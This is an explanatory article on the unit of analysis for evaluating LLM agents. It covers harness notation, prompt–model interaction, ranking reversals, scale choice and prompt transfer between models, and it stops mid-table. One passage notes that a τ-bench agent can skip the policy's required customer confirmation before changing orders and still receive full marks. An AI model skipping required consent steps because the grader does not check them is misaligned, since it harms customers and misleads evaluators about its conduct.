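# Prompt, model, skill or whole system: choosing the unit of analysis for the behaviour of LLM agents

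## What is a unit of analysis, and what are the candidates for an LLM agent?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task by taking actions, such as looking up a record or editing a file, and using the result of each action to choose the next. Coding assistants like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents, and so are many customer-service bots. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Companies use the scores to choose a model, revise its instructions, or pick a finished product.

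The model, the text someone wrote for it and the software that runs it together produce such a score. The unit of analysis is what a conclusion is about, and for an agent it might be any one of these or the whole system. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) argues that evaluators have traditionally used the model as their unit and that this is no longer enough for agents. A small example of an agent at work helps explain this view.

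### One step of a refund

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that does customer support for an online shop. The shop has a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders, fifteen tools for reading or changing it, and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. In one task a customer called Mei Davis wants, among other things, to return a water bottle.

At each step, the software around the model assembles a text containing the shop's policy, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far. The model receives this text and writes a response, such as a call to the returns tool with an order number, an item number and a credit card on file. The order doesn't change until the software runs the call, so *When Agents Fail* (2026) distinguishes the model's proposals from executed actions. After running the call, the software adds the result to its record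 and checks whether to continue. If it continues, the next text includes confirmation that the return went through.

This surrounding software is the harness, which many papers call a scaffold. It builds the model's context, executes its tool calls, manages memory and controls when the agent stops. The model is the trained network, with fixed weights, that turns a text context into a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one). Drawing tokens one at a time produces a response. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it "remembers" about Mei Davis is information the harness put back into the context.

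*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, gives a notation for the loop. An agent is a pair $(m, h)$ of a model and a harness, and the harness is three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. On a task $x$, the agent makes the same three moves at every step $t$, starting from the state $s_t$, which consists of the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the database and the remaining budget.

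1. The context builder selects from all this the text that the model receives: $c_t = C_h(s_t)$.
2. The model responds: $a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$. The symbol $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$ stands for the model's probability distribution over responses, given that text, and the sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", so $a_t$ is one sampled response.
3. The executor carries the action out, updates the state and collects an observation $o_t$ (the order's new status, or an error message): $(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t; x)$.

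Before each step, the harness applies its stopping rule $T_h$ and continues if $T_h(s_t) = 0$. When the loop ends, the task's scoring rule maps the record of the run to a number between 0 and 1.

The model appears in only one of the three expressions. It interacts with the shop only through the text it receives and the response it produces, and the harness handles both. Two harnesses can start from the same state and give the same model different text. Runs can also differ by chance, because the model's response is a random draw and the surroundings can be unpredictable. In τ-bench, the database always reacts to a given call in the same way, but the simulated customer words her replies differently from run to run.

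An ordinary question to a chatbot also fits this scheme. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats it as the degenerate case, an agent that makes one model call and takes no external action.

### Where the prompt, the skill bundle and the system sit

The prompt is the set of instructions written for the model. It includes the task request and the system prompt, which stays at the start of the context throughout, but not the weights or the software. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, the support agent's system prompt is a few lines long, with a slot for the shop's policy. Those lines tell the model that it is a customer service agent and that in each turn it can either send a message or make a tool call, but not both. The retail policy inserted in the slot is several pages long. It requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and it requires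 the agent to list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit yes before making it.

The notation above has no separate symbol for the prompt. The prompt reaches the model through $C_h$, and Wang and colleagues count each harness's prompts as part of that harness. This is reasonable when comparing products as shipped, but it hides the fact that people often change a prompt and leave everything else alone. For example, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a research team that kept the same model but rewrote the system prompt of its career reflection agent for a second study, because participants in the first had found the agent repetitive.

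A rule about refunds doesn't have to be in the prompt. Yao and colleagues explain that the code of the tools enforces some of their shop's restrictions. If the model names a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error, whatever the prompt contains. But the agent can skip its duty to ask the customer first and still receive full marks, because scoring is based on the final database and whether the replies contain the required information. An observer who saw only refunds that were handled well could not tell which good behaviours came from the model, the policy text or a check in the code.

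A skill bundle is a directory of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, containing a name, a description and instructions. Our shop might keep a folder called "refunds" with the procedure in SKILL.md, a short script that calculates the refundable amount, and a reference file on gift cards. Such a folder is part prompt and part software, since its instructions join the context once the agent has loaded them, while its script runs as code through the executor.

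The system is the complete agent as run, consisting of the model, prompt, harness, skill bundles, tools and memory. A configuration is a particular combination of model, prompt, harness and skill bundles. If the shop replaces its refunds folder with a newer version, it has a new configuration, even though customers see the same chat window.

These terms have no fixed meanings. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the execution layer, though it acknowledges that several products use "harness" for everything except the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) groups stopping criteria with retries and delegation to other agents in a "control loop", instead of treating the stopping rule as a separate component. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026)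 counts software as an agent harness only if it also has control mechanisms, meaning limits and verification.

The evaluation harness is different software from the agent harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the infrastructure that runs a test from end to end, from supplying instructions and tools to grading. *What makes a harness a harness* distinguishes the two by when they act, with the agent harness acting during the task and the evaluation harness afterwards. This distinction is slightly too simple, because on Anthropic's definition the evaluation harness supplies instructions before the agent starts. Some of the prompt may therefore belong to the test and not to the agent.

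Definitions also differ on where the system ends. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) takes as its unit a configured system $S = (M, H, E, U)$, where $E$ is the environment the agent operates in and $U$ is the person or institution that delegates authority to it. *When Agents Fail* leaves the environment and the success criteria outside the harness. The wider definition suits a question about one deployment, where the shop's database and the manager who authorised refunds both affect what happens to customers. The narrower definition is more convenient for comparing two agents, because the environment should be the same for both.

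### Runs, tasks and the thing compared

Statisticians distinguish the unit of analysis from the unit of observation, which is what the researcher measures. In an example from the textbook chapter *Units of observation and units of analysis*, five cars get four tyres each of brand A, five other cars get brand B, and after a year someone measures the wear on all forty tyres. The unit of observation is the tyre. The four tyres on one car have had the same driver and covered much the same distance, so the unit of analysis is the car and the sample size is ten.

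Researchers often count observations as if each were an independent unit. *Units of analysis* (Altman and Bland, 1997) cites an arthritis trial that reported a P value of 0.00000001 from 3,944 observations on 58 patients. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed animal experiments that treated parents and measured effects in their offspring, and found that only 22% had replicated the right unit.

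For agents, the unit of observation is a single run, meaning one attempt by one configuration at one task. Anthropic calls it a trial, and Wang and colleagues call it an episode. They collected 8,025 episodes by running five models in each of five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each. That is a lot of evidence for some purposes, but for conclusions about language models in general, the sample is only five models.

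The tasks in a benchmark are also a sample. The task about Mei Davis's water bottle stands in for the requests that real customers will make. Rerunning the same tasks shows how consistent an agent is on those tasks, but gives no information about others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) draws on more than 18,000 runs of agents doing scientific work. About 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was noise between runs of the same configuration, so repeating runs was worthwhile. But the runs cover only four tasks in two scientific domains, so the relevant sample size for judging how the findings carry over to a new task is four.

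The τ-bench results show that runs of the same task are strongly correlated. In 2024, gpt-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight of eight attempts for about 2% of them (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02). Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, so the agent must have been nearly certain to solve some tasks and quite likely to fail others. An evaluator who treats eight runs of one task as eight independent tasks will be far too confident about how the agent would do on new tasks.

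### Four candidates

Textbooks use "unit of analysis" to mean both what a conclusion is about and what counts as one independent case. The dispute over LLM agents is mostly about the first meaning, and people give four different answers.

- Prompt writers take the prompt as the unit, as the career-reflection team did when it looked for better instructions for a model it already had.
- Model leaderboards take the model, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes their standard practice as reporting one number per model and benchmark and crediting it to the model.
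- Skill libraries take the skill bundle: the registry that carries Tessl's *Agent Skills Portable Format*, for instance, shows a quality score of 94% for that one skill.
- Buyers of finished agents take the system, because that is what they will run, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, agree that evaluating whole systems is what answers a question about deployment.

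All four could serve as units of analysis without conflict if each part contributed a fixed amount to the score. A main effect is the average change in a score when one factor changes, taken over the levels of the other factors. Suppose the shop tries a longer refund policy with two models and both scores improve by the same amount. The main effect of the policy then equals the improvement with each model, and the shop can recommend the policy without mentioning a model.

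Suppose instead that the longer policy helps one model and confuses the other. The average effect might be near zero, which would describe neither model. An interaction is the part of a score that belongs to a combination of components and can't be recovered by adding up their main effects. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports an interaction in its own experiments, where a larger budget mainly raised scores when the agent had enough information or a large enough model to use it, and could lower them otherwise. Whether a bigger budget helps in those experiments therefore depends on the rest of the configuration. A more formal test is needed to decide how large an interaction must be before it no longer makes sense to speak of separate contributions.

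### 62 against 58

Zhu and colleagues give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both models ran in one harness, with the same prompt, tools and budget, the four-point difference is evidence about the models, at least inside that harness. If each model instead ran in an agent that its own engineers had tuned, the difference is evidence about the two systems, and the lower-scoring system may well contain the better model. Zhu and colleagues compare this with motor racing, where an engineer can test an engine on a bench, but a lap time depends on the car, driver, tyres and strategy together.

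They call the line between what belongs to the thing under comparison and what belongs to the test conditions the candidate boundary. They draw it around either a model or a complete system, and base a scheme of comparison classes on that choice. Smaller units also need a boundary. If two refund agents have the same model and harness but different policy texts, scores of 62 and 58 are a result about prompts. If the agents differ instead in that only one loads the refunds folder, the scores are a result about a skill bundle. The difference may also be too small to mean much, since four points on a benchmark of 115 tasks, the size of τ-bench's retail set, is fewer than five tasks.

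Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, write that developers new to harness engineering run a standard benchmark, see the composite score shift by a few percentage points and have no idea why. Those developers at least know what they changed, but a reader who sees scores of 62 and 58 on a leaderboard usually doesn't know what differed between the two agents. The reader therefore can't tell whether the model, the prompt, the skill bundle or the whole product is better.

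## What does it mean to say that prompt and model cannot be separated?

Given a pair of scores like 62 and 58, some people say that nobody could ever work out how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the prompts, because the two can't be separated. Vera Zúñiga (2026) takes a similar view in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, concluding that for the behaviour measured there "the unit of explanation is the prompt-model pair". People who call prompt and model inseparable may be making any of three claims.

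- Joint production: neither a prompt nor a model produces behaviour alone.
- Non-additivity: the score of a combination is not the sum of a fixed contribution from the model and a fixed contribution from the prompt.
- Ranking reversal: two models, or two prompts, change order when the other factor changes.

In every agent, the prompt and model jointly produce the behaviour. Whether their effects are also non-additive is an empirical question, and the answer may be no for a particular set of models and prompts. A ranking reversal always involves non-additivity, but effects can be non-additive without changing the ranking.

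### The area of a rectangle

Biologists argued about nature and nurture in these terms long before language models existed. CfEY's *Genetic Nurture* (2021), an article about genes and education, credits the neuroscientist Donald Hebb with saying that asking whether nature or nurture matters more for a trait is like asking whether length or width matters more for the area of a rectangle. A rectangle 6 cm long and 4 cm wide has an area of 24 square centimetres, and no part of that area can be attributed to the length alone.

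The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the example of two men building a wall in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If both men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man only makes mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks tells us nothing about who contributed more. A prompt and a model are like mortar and bricks in this respect, because neither can carry out a task without the other.

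The prompt and model produce an agent's behaviour jointly, but this doesn't block any conclusion that an evaluator is likely to want. Macmillan's textbook figure *A geometric analogy to heritability* illustrates why. Nobody can divide one rectangle's area between its length and its width, but if several rectangles have the same width, the differences in their areas come entirely from length. Similarly, if two agents differ only in their models and score 62 and 58, the difference in scores is evidence about the models.

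Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, turns this idea into a definition. The strength of a cause is

$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W),$$

where $E$ is the size of the effect, $C_1$ is the cause as it actually was, $C_0$ is the alternative we compare it with, and $W$ is the background, which stays the same in both terms. A swap test, which reruns an agent with one part replaced and everything else held fixed, measures this quantity. If the refund shop's agent scores 50 with the old policy text and 70 with a new one, the new text is worth 20 points over the old one, with that model and harness and on those tasks.

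Swap tests are much easier with agents than with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes a thought experiment in which two students, one 6′2″ tall and the other 4′2″, are cloned and each clone is raised in the other student's environment. If each clone grows as tall as the student it was cloned from, the original difference was genetic. If it grows as tall as the other student, the difference was environmental. Nobody can run this experiment on people, but an evaluator can run one model with as many prompts as the budget allows.

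The claim that prompt and model jointly produce behaviour can fairly be criticised as trivial, because everything interacts with everything in that sense. Writing about genetics, Gry Oftedal distinguishes this loose sense of interaction, in which both factors contribute, from the strict statistical sense. Genes and environment may always interact loosely without interacting statistically. The same is true of prompts and models, so the claim that their effects are non-additive needs evidence of its own.

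### Four scores

Suppose the refund shop tries two models, A and B, with two versions of its policy prompt, P and Q. It keeps everything else the same and runs enough tasks that chance has a negligible effect on the results.

| | Prompt P | Prompt Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Average | 55 | 60 | 57.5 |

The usual way to analyse such a table is to write the score of model $m$ with prompt $p$ as

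$$y_{mp} = \mu + a_m + b_p + g_{mp}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, 57.5. The main effect of the model, $a_m$, is that model's average minus $\mu$, which is +2.5 for A and −2.5 for B. The main effect of the prompt, $b_p$, is −2.5 for P and +2.5 for Q. The interaction $g_{mp}$ is the score minus the other three terms. For model A with prompt Q, those terms add up to 62.5, but the score is 70, so the interaction is +7.5. It is also +7.5 for model B with prompt P, and −7.5 for the other two combinations.

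We compare the sizes of the terms by squaring each one and adding the squares over the four cells. The sum is 4 × 2.5² = 25 for the models, 25 for the prompts, and 4 × 7.5² = 225 for the interaction. The interaction therefore accounts for 225/275, or about 82%, of the variation.

A version of the clone experiment illustrates this. Suppose the shop's engineers wrote Q while working with model A and P while working with model B, and the two agents score 70 and 60. When the engineers exchange the prompts, both agents score 50, so model A and prompt Q score 70 only when they are used together. The total of the two scores falls from 130 to 100. If the effects of model and prompt were additive, the total would not change, because each model and each prompt is used once before the exchange and once after it.

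An interaction of 82% is extreme. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same equation, with an extra term for chance, to answers from 12 models. Each model answered ten prompts asking for things to do with a plastic bottle, 100 times per prompt. The interaction accounted for about 12% of the variation in the answers' originality, compared with 41% for the models and 36% for the prompts. With proportions like these, the main effects are a decent guide to most combinations, though they can still be wrong about a particular one.

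### Shares of credit depend on the mix

Such percentages do not measure the importance of the model and the importance of the prompt, because the effects of the two are not additive. Lewontin explains why in his main argument about heritability, which is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Some researchers took high heritability as a sign that changing the environment would achieve little. Lewontin replied that a trait can have a heritability of 1 in some population, and a simple change in the environment can later alter this completely.

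The problem lies in the averages. Model A's average of 60 gives equal weight to prompts P and Q, and a different weighting would produce a different main effect. Lewontin calls this kind of analysis "local", because its results depend on which genotypes and environments happen to be in the population, and how common each one is. Here is what happens to the shop's analysis if the two models run equally often but the mix of prompts changes:

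| Mix of prompts | Average of A | Average of B | Share: models | Share: prompts | Share: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half P, half Q | 60 | 55 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 90% Q | 68 | 51 | 76% | 2% | 21% |
| 90% P | 52 | 59 | 35% | 6% | 58% |

The four underlying scores are the same in every row. An evaluator who happened to collect mostly runs with prompt Q would report that the choice of model matters far more than anything else. Lewontin therefore rejects the argument that the effects of the factors can be assumed to add when the measured interaction is small. A study that covers a narrow range of conditions will usually underestimate how much the factors interact over the whole range.

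*Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, asks whether the right mix would be a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced. The refund shop can reasonably weight prompts by how often it expects to use them. Readers of a public leaderboard use many different prompts, so no mix is right for all of them.

A small share is also ambiguous. Models may hardly respond to changes in the prompt, or the prompts in the study may hardly have differed in the relevant way. Haase and colleagues found that prompts explained only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas per answer, and they point out that their prompts didn't address the number of ideas. If the prompts had specified five, ten or fifty ideas, the share would surely have been much larger.

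Fixing one factor does not always reduce the variation either. With equal weights, the four scores have a variance of 68.75. If the shop standardises on prompt Q, the remaining scores are 70 and 50, with a variance of 100. Lewontin made the same observation about holding the environment constant in a population. A benchmark that imposes a single prompt to try to remove noise may therefore exaggerate the differences between models, depending on the prompt.

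Lewontin allows one exception, which is when the effects are additive. If Q added 10 points to every model's score, the gap between A and B would be the same for any mix of prompts, and the main effects would describe how the prompt works, not just the sample. Even then, the share of variation each factor accounts for would be a poor guide to decisions. In Northcott's example, fertiliser and breed have additive effects on plant height, and fertiliser accounts for 36 times as much of the variation. But the farmer needs to compare the gains from the available options. If the farmer can afford only a slight improvement in fertiliser, it adds 3 units of height, while changing the breed would add 5.

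Lewontin's alternative to dividing up the variation is to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. For the refund shop, this is the table of four scores. The table is less compact than a percentage, but it doesn't depend on how often people use each prompt.

### When the order changes

The table of four scores contains two ranking reversals. Model B beats model A by 10 points with prompt P, but model A beats model B by 20 points with prompt Q. The better prompt also depends on the model, since Q is better for model A and P is better for model B. A reversal means that no single ranking holds in every case. Model A has the higher average score, but a company that has to keep prompt P for legal reasons should still choose model B.

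In a table of this size, the models change order between prompts exactly when the interaction is larger than the main effect of the model, ignoring signs, as it is here (7.5 against 2.5). If we add 20 points to both of model A's scores, the interaction is still 7.5, but the main effect of the model rises to 12.5, and A wins with either prompt. The prompts still change order between models, because their main effect is also unchanged. So an evaluator may be able to rank the models in a study but not the prompts, or the other way round.

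Small interactions can also reverse rankings. Suppose model A scores 30 with prompt P and 72 with prompt Q, while model B scores 31 and 69. The models change order even though nearly all the variation comes from the prompts and the interaction accounts for only about 0.25% of it. This matters in practice because closely matched models are common at the top of leaderboards. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* similarly notes that a large interaction, measured relative to the noise between runs, is neither necessary nor sufficient for rankings to flip. Evaluators should therefore count reversals directly and check that they aren't accidental, since a one-point lead on a short benchmark may disappear in the next run.

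Reversals also occur in real data. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) describes a British study of hormone-replacement therapy and cancer of the womb lining. Among women of normal weight, those who had ever used one type of therapy had about 1.5 times the risk of those who had never used it, but among obese women, users had only about two-thirds the risk of never-users. An average over all women would be useless to a doctor. Berrington de González and Cox call such cases relatively rare, and most of their examples come from epidemiology. In Lewontin's data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, many genotypes change rank from one temperature to another. How often prompts change rank from one model to another has to be measured in experiments on prompts and models.

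Most evidence about prompts comes from scores on tasks, so it can't show whether an interaction between prompt and model comes from skills such as following instructions or from something more basic in how a model predicts text. Vera Zúñiga ran a test that has no task. Vera Zúñiga gave a small model two random tokens, took the most probable next token, fed the latest two tokens back in, and kept repeating this. From some starting points, the model ends up repeating a single token forever. The test measures how often this happens across 96 starting points.

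Putting the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents in front of the text raised the fraction in two models and lowered it in four. For example, it rose from 0.21 to 0.98 in Falcon3-1B-Base and fell from 0.51 to 0 in Qwen1.5-1.8B. Vera Zúñiga then tried to explain the direction of the change by the length of the added text, its content and the type of model, but withdrew each explanation when more models or texts contradicted it.

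This is good evidence that a prompt's effect can reverse even when there is nothing for the model to get right or wrong. It is much weaker evidence about agents. The models are small and see only two tokens of running text at a time, whereas an agent's context often runs to thousands. When the models see sixteen tokens, the effect can't be measured in four of the six because they no longer settle on a repeated token. Vera Zúñiga claims only that several natural explanations in terms of separate factors failed, not that none exists.

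### Points and log-odds

A statistician may object that non-additivity depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a new prompt raises one model's success rate from 50% to 80% and another's from 80% to 94.1%. In percentage points there is an interaction, because the first model gained 30 points and the second about 14, though the second had only 20 left to gain. But the prompt quadrupled both models' odds of success, from 1:1 to 4:1 and from 4:1 to 16:1. Both therefore gained the same amount in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and on that scale the interaction disappears.

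Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the scale makes the effects additive. The interaction between a rectangle's length and width is an example. Doubling the width of a 3 by 4 rectangle adds 12 to its area, while doubling the width of a 6 by 4 rectangle adds 24, so the effects on area aren't additive. They become additive on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of the area is the logarithm of the length plus the logarithm of the width. The rectangle illustrates joint production well but is misleading about ranking reversal, because a longer rectangle has a larger area than a shorter one at every width.

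A ranking reversal remains after any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. If model B beats model A with prompt P and A beats B with prompt Q, both results will still hold after the change. Additive effects would require the gap between A and B to be the same with both prompts, which is impossible if the gap changes sign. In the shop's table, switching from P to Q raises model A's log-odds by 0.85 and lowers model B's by 0.41. The scale objection is therefore strong against non-additivity without a reversal, but does not apply when there is a reversal.

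Berrington de González and Cox warn that considering only reversals would overlook important interactions, and they suggest choosing a scale to fit the purpose. In a lung cancer study they discuss, smoking multiplied the risk by about 22, exposure to asbestos above a certain level multiplied it by about 10, and the two together multiplied it by 43. The combined figure would be about 221 if the effects multiplied and about 31 if the extra risks added up. The data were consistent with adding. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special campaign against smoking, so the number of extra cancers was the right comparison. On that scale, smoking did about as much harm to asbestos workers as to anyone else.

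The refund shop should similarly count in points if it wants to know how many more customers will get a correct refund. A researcher who wants to predict how an untested combination will perform may do better with log-odds. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did this for coding agents. They gave each model an ability $\theta_m$, each harness an ability $\theta_s$ and each task a difficulty $\beta_j$, and predicted success with

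$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The harness here includes the system prompt. The formula has no interaction term between model and harness, so if it were exactly right, no change of harness could reverse the order of two models.

The additive formula predicted well. Ge and colleagues compared it with a standard version that allows for any interaction between model and harness by giving each combination its own ability. They measured the chance that a successful run gets a higher predicted probability of success than a failed one. On runs not used to fit either version, the additive formula was only 0.001 worse on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, and no worse on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

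This is evidence against large interactions, but the measure isn't very sensitive to them. In a test on unseen combinations of model and harness from SWE-bench Verified, the additive formula scored 0.930, while a predictor that used only how often other agents had solved each task scored 0.852. Much of the formula's success therefore comes from differences in task difficulty. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of the two abilities with the larger of the two, which is far from additive, the score on held-out runs fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. A formula can also predict most runs correctly and still rank two close models in the wrong order. Ge and colleagues add that the independence of model and harness may not last as companies train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

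### Credit inside a working agent

Some people think that dividing credit among the parts of a working agent is a category error on any scale. Lewontin makes a similar claim about single outcomes, arguing that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to assign each a quantity of the result. On this view, an agent that scores 70 works as a whole, and it makes no sense to ask how much of the 70 belongs to its prompt.

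Northcott thinks that we can assign responsibility even for the height of an individual plant, as long as we say what we are comparing it with. If model A scores 70 with prompt Q and 50 with prompt P, and model B scores 50 with prompt Q, then prompt Q adds 20 points compared with prompt P, and model A adds 20 compared with model B. Compared with having no prompt or no model, each adds the full 70, and this comparison makes it seem absurd to ask how much each contributes. Each figure is correct for its own comparison. The figures needn't add up to 70, because each is a difference between two agents' scores, not a share of one agent's score.

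The objection is therefore right that there is no single correct division, and the problem is worse when several parts change at once. Suppose the shop moves from model B with prompt P to model A with prompt Q, and its score rises from 60 to 70. If we imagine the model changing first, the score drops to 50 and then rises to 70, so the new model lowered the score by 10 points and the new prompt raised it by 20. If we imagine the prompt changing first, the new prompt lowered the score by 10 points and the new model raised it by 20. Both accounts are arithmetically correct, and averaging them to give each part 5 points would only be a convention.

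*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts the category-error objection as a description of deployment, where a company improves the agent as a whole and doesn't need to know how much each part contributed. It rejects the objection for evaluations that compare models, because those have to isolate the model's contribution. The refund shop can report that its new system is 10 points better than its old one without running more tests. To tell other companies that model A is better than model B, it needs the two missing scores, which would show that which model is better depends on the prompt.

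## Does a prompt have the same effect on different models?

When a company replaces the model in a working agent, it usually wants to keep the prompt. The refund shop may have spent months improving its policy text on model A and want to know how much of that work will still help on model B. That depends on transfer, the effect that a prompt developed on one model has on another.

Prompts transferred poorly even between models far smaller than today's. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) varied the order of a few worked examples in a prompt. Vera Zúñiga, who reviews this literature, reports that one fixed order gave 88.7% accuracy with one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% with another. The rankings of prompts on models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters had a correlation of only 0.05, so the small model's ranking was almost no use for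 predicting the large model's.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found much the same for formatting. According to Vera Zúñiga, a format's score on one model correlated only weakly with its score on another. When Sclar and colleagues changed formats in small steps, two successive steps moved accuracy in the same direction about a third of the time, as chance would produce. A prompt writer therefore couldn't improve a format by continuing in a direction that had just helped.

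### Prompts moved between models

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well system prompts transfer among eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. The task was ANLI, in which a model reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They optimised a prompt for each model with GEPA, which has another language model rewrite the prompt in response to its failures. They then tested each of the eleven optimised prompts on all eleven models, using 400 questions.

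In the 110 cases where a model received a prompt optimised for a different model, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, or about six questions in 400, compared with the recipient's original prompt. Giving one model's prompt to a second model also had a different effect from giving the second model's prompt to the first. On average, recipients gave the same answer as before to 90.4% of the questions. Transferred prompts usually gave no benefit or did slight harm, and rarely made a model much less accurate. With only about 38 answers changing, chance alone could move one model's accuracy by two or three points, so the average is more informative than any single pair.

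In a second test, Chlenski and colleagues gave every model the same ten prompts from one GEPA run and measured how far each prompt shifted the model's log-odds on each question. A prompt mostly didn't shift the same questions in different models. On average, the shifts in one model accounted for about 9% of the variation in the shifts in another. The shifts were barely related even between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose log-odds under the same prompt were very similar.

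Some of this disagreement may come from the measurement. The companies' interfaces return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and on ANLI they omitted between 13.5% and 51% of the scores the analysis needed. Chlenski and colleagues filled in missing scores with a low value, and on another benchmark they found that this sharply reduced the measured agreement. But the Qwen models ran on the researchers' own hardware, with no missing scores, and their shifts were no more closely related.

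Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They gave eight models 559 chess puzzles, each with the position written as text and a list of legal moves. Every model started with a one-sentence prompt asking for the best move, and six optimisers then tried to improve it by adding instructions, worked examples or both. For seven of the models, Lesort and colleagues took the prompt with the highest score and gave it to each of the other seven. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 resulting pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

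The prompts differed greatly in how well they transferred. The prompt from Jev 1.13, a weak player that picks from the legal moves instead of writing text, improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, a higher average than any optimiser had reached by working on DeepSeek directly. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but made five of the other seven worse, so picking the prompt with the largest such gain would have been the wrong way to choose one to share.

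Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by its score on the same puzzles they used for the transfer test, so each prompt's gain on its original model is probably exaggerated. The smallest of the seven gains from Jev's prompt was 0.18 points, or one puzzle.

Borrowed prompts may have helped more often in chess because the baseline prompt was weaker. It was a single sentence, so almost any sensible advice could improve it, while the ANLI baseline already listed the three permitted answers. A prompt's effect is always measured against another prompt, so a weak baseline makes prompts appear to transfer better between models.

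The opposite mistake is to judge how well a prompt transfers by comparing its score on the new model with its score on the original one. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that have nothing to do with the task but raise accuracy anyway. They tried the prompts found for OLMo-3-7B on two smaller models and concluded that such prompts generally transfer poorly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OLMo scored 89.7% and the smaller models scored 37.8% and 36.5%. But the smaller models are worse at maths with any prompt, so it would be fairer to compare their scores with those they get from prompts that the same search found for them.

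| Benchmark | Model | Its own prompt | OLMo's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 38.7% | 36.5% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 20.7% | 15.3% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 40.2% | 38.0% |
| MedQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 40.4% | 38.4% |

OLMo's prompt is worse in every row, but the difference is large in only one. Changing the task could lower scores far more than changing the model. OLMo itself scored 14.2% on GSM8K with a prompt found for medical questions.

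### A test with no task

All these experiments count correct answers or measure the odds of permitted ones. Vera Zúñiga's test has no task, and measures how often a model that is fed its own output ends up repeating one token forever. Here are the results for all six models, as fractions of the 96 starting points, with and without the nine tokens from a table of contents:

| Model | Without the nine tokens | With them |
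|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B-Base | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Minerva-3B-base | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| pythia-410m-deduped | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.01 |

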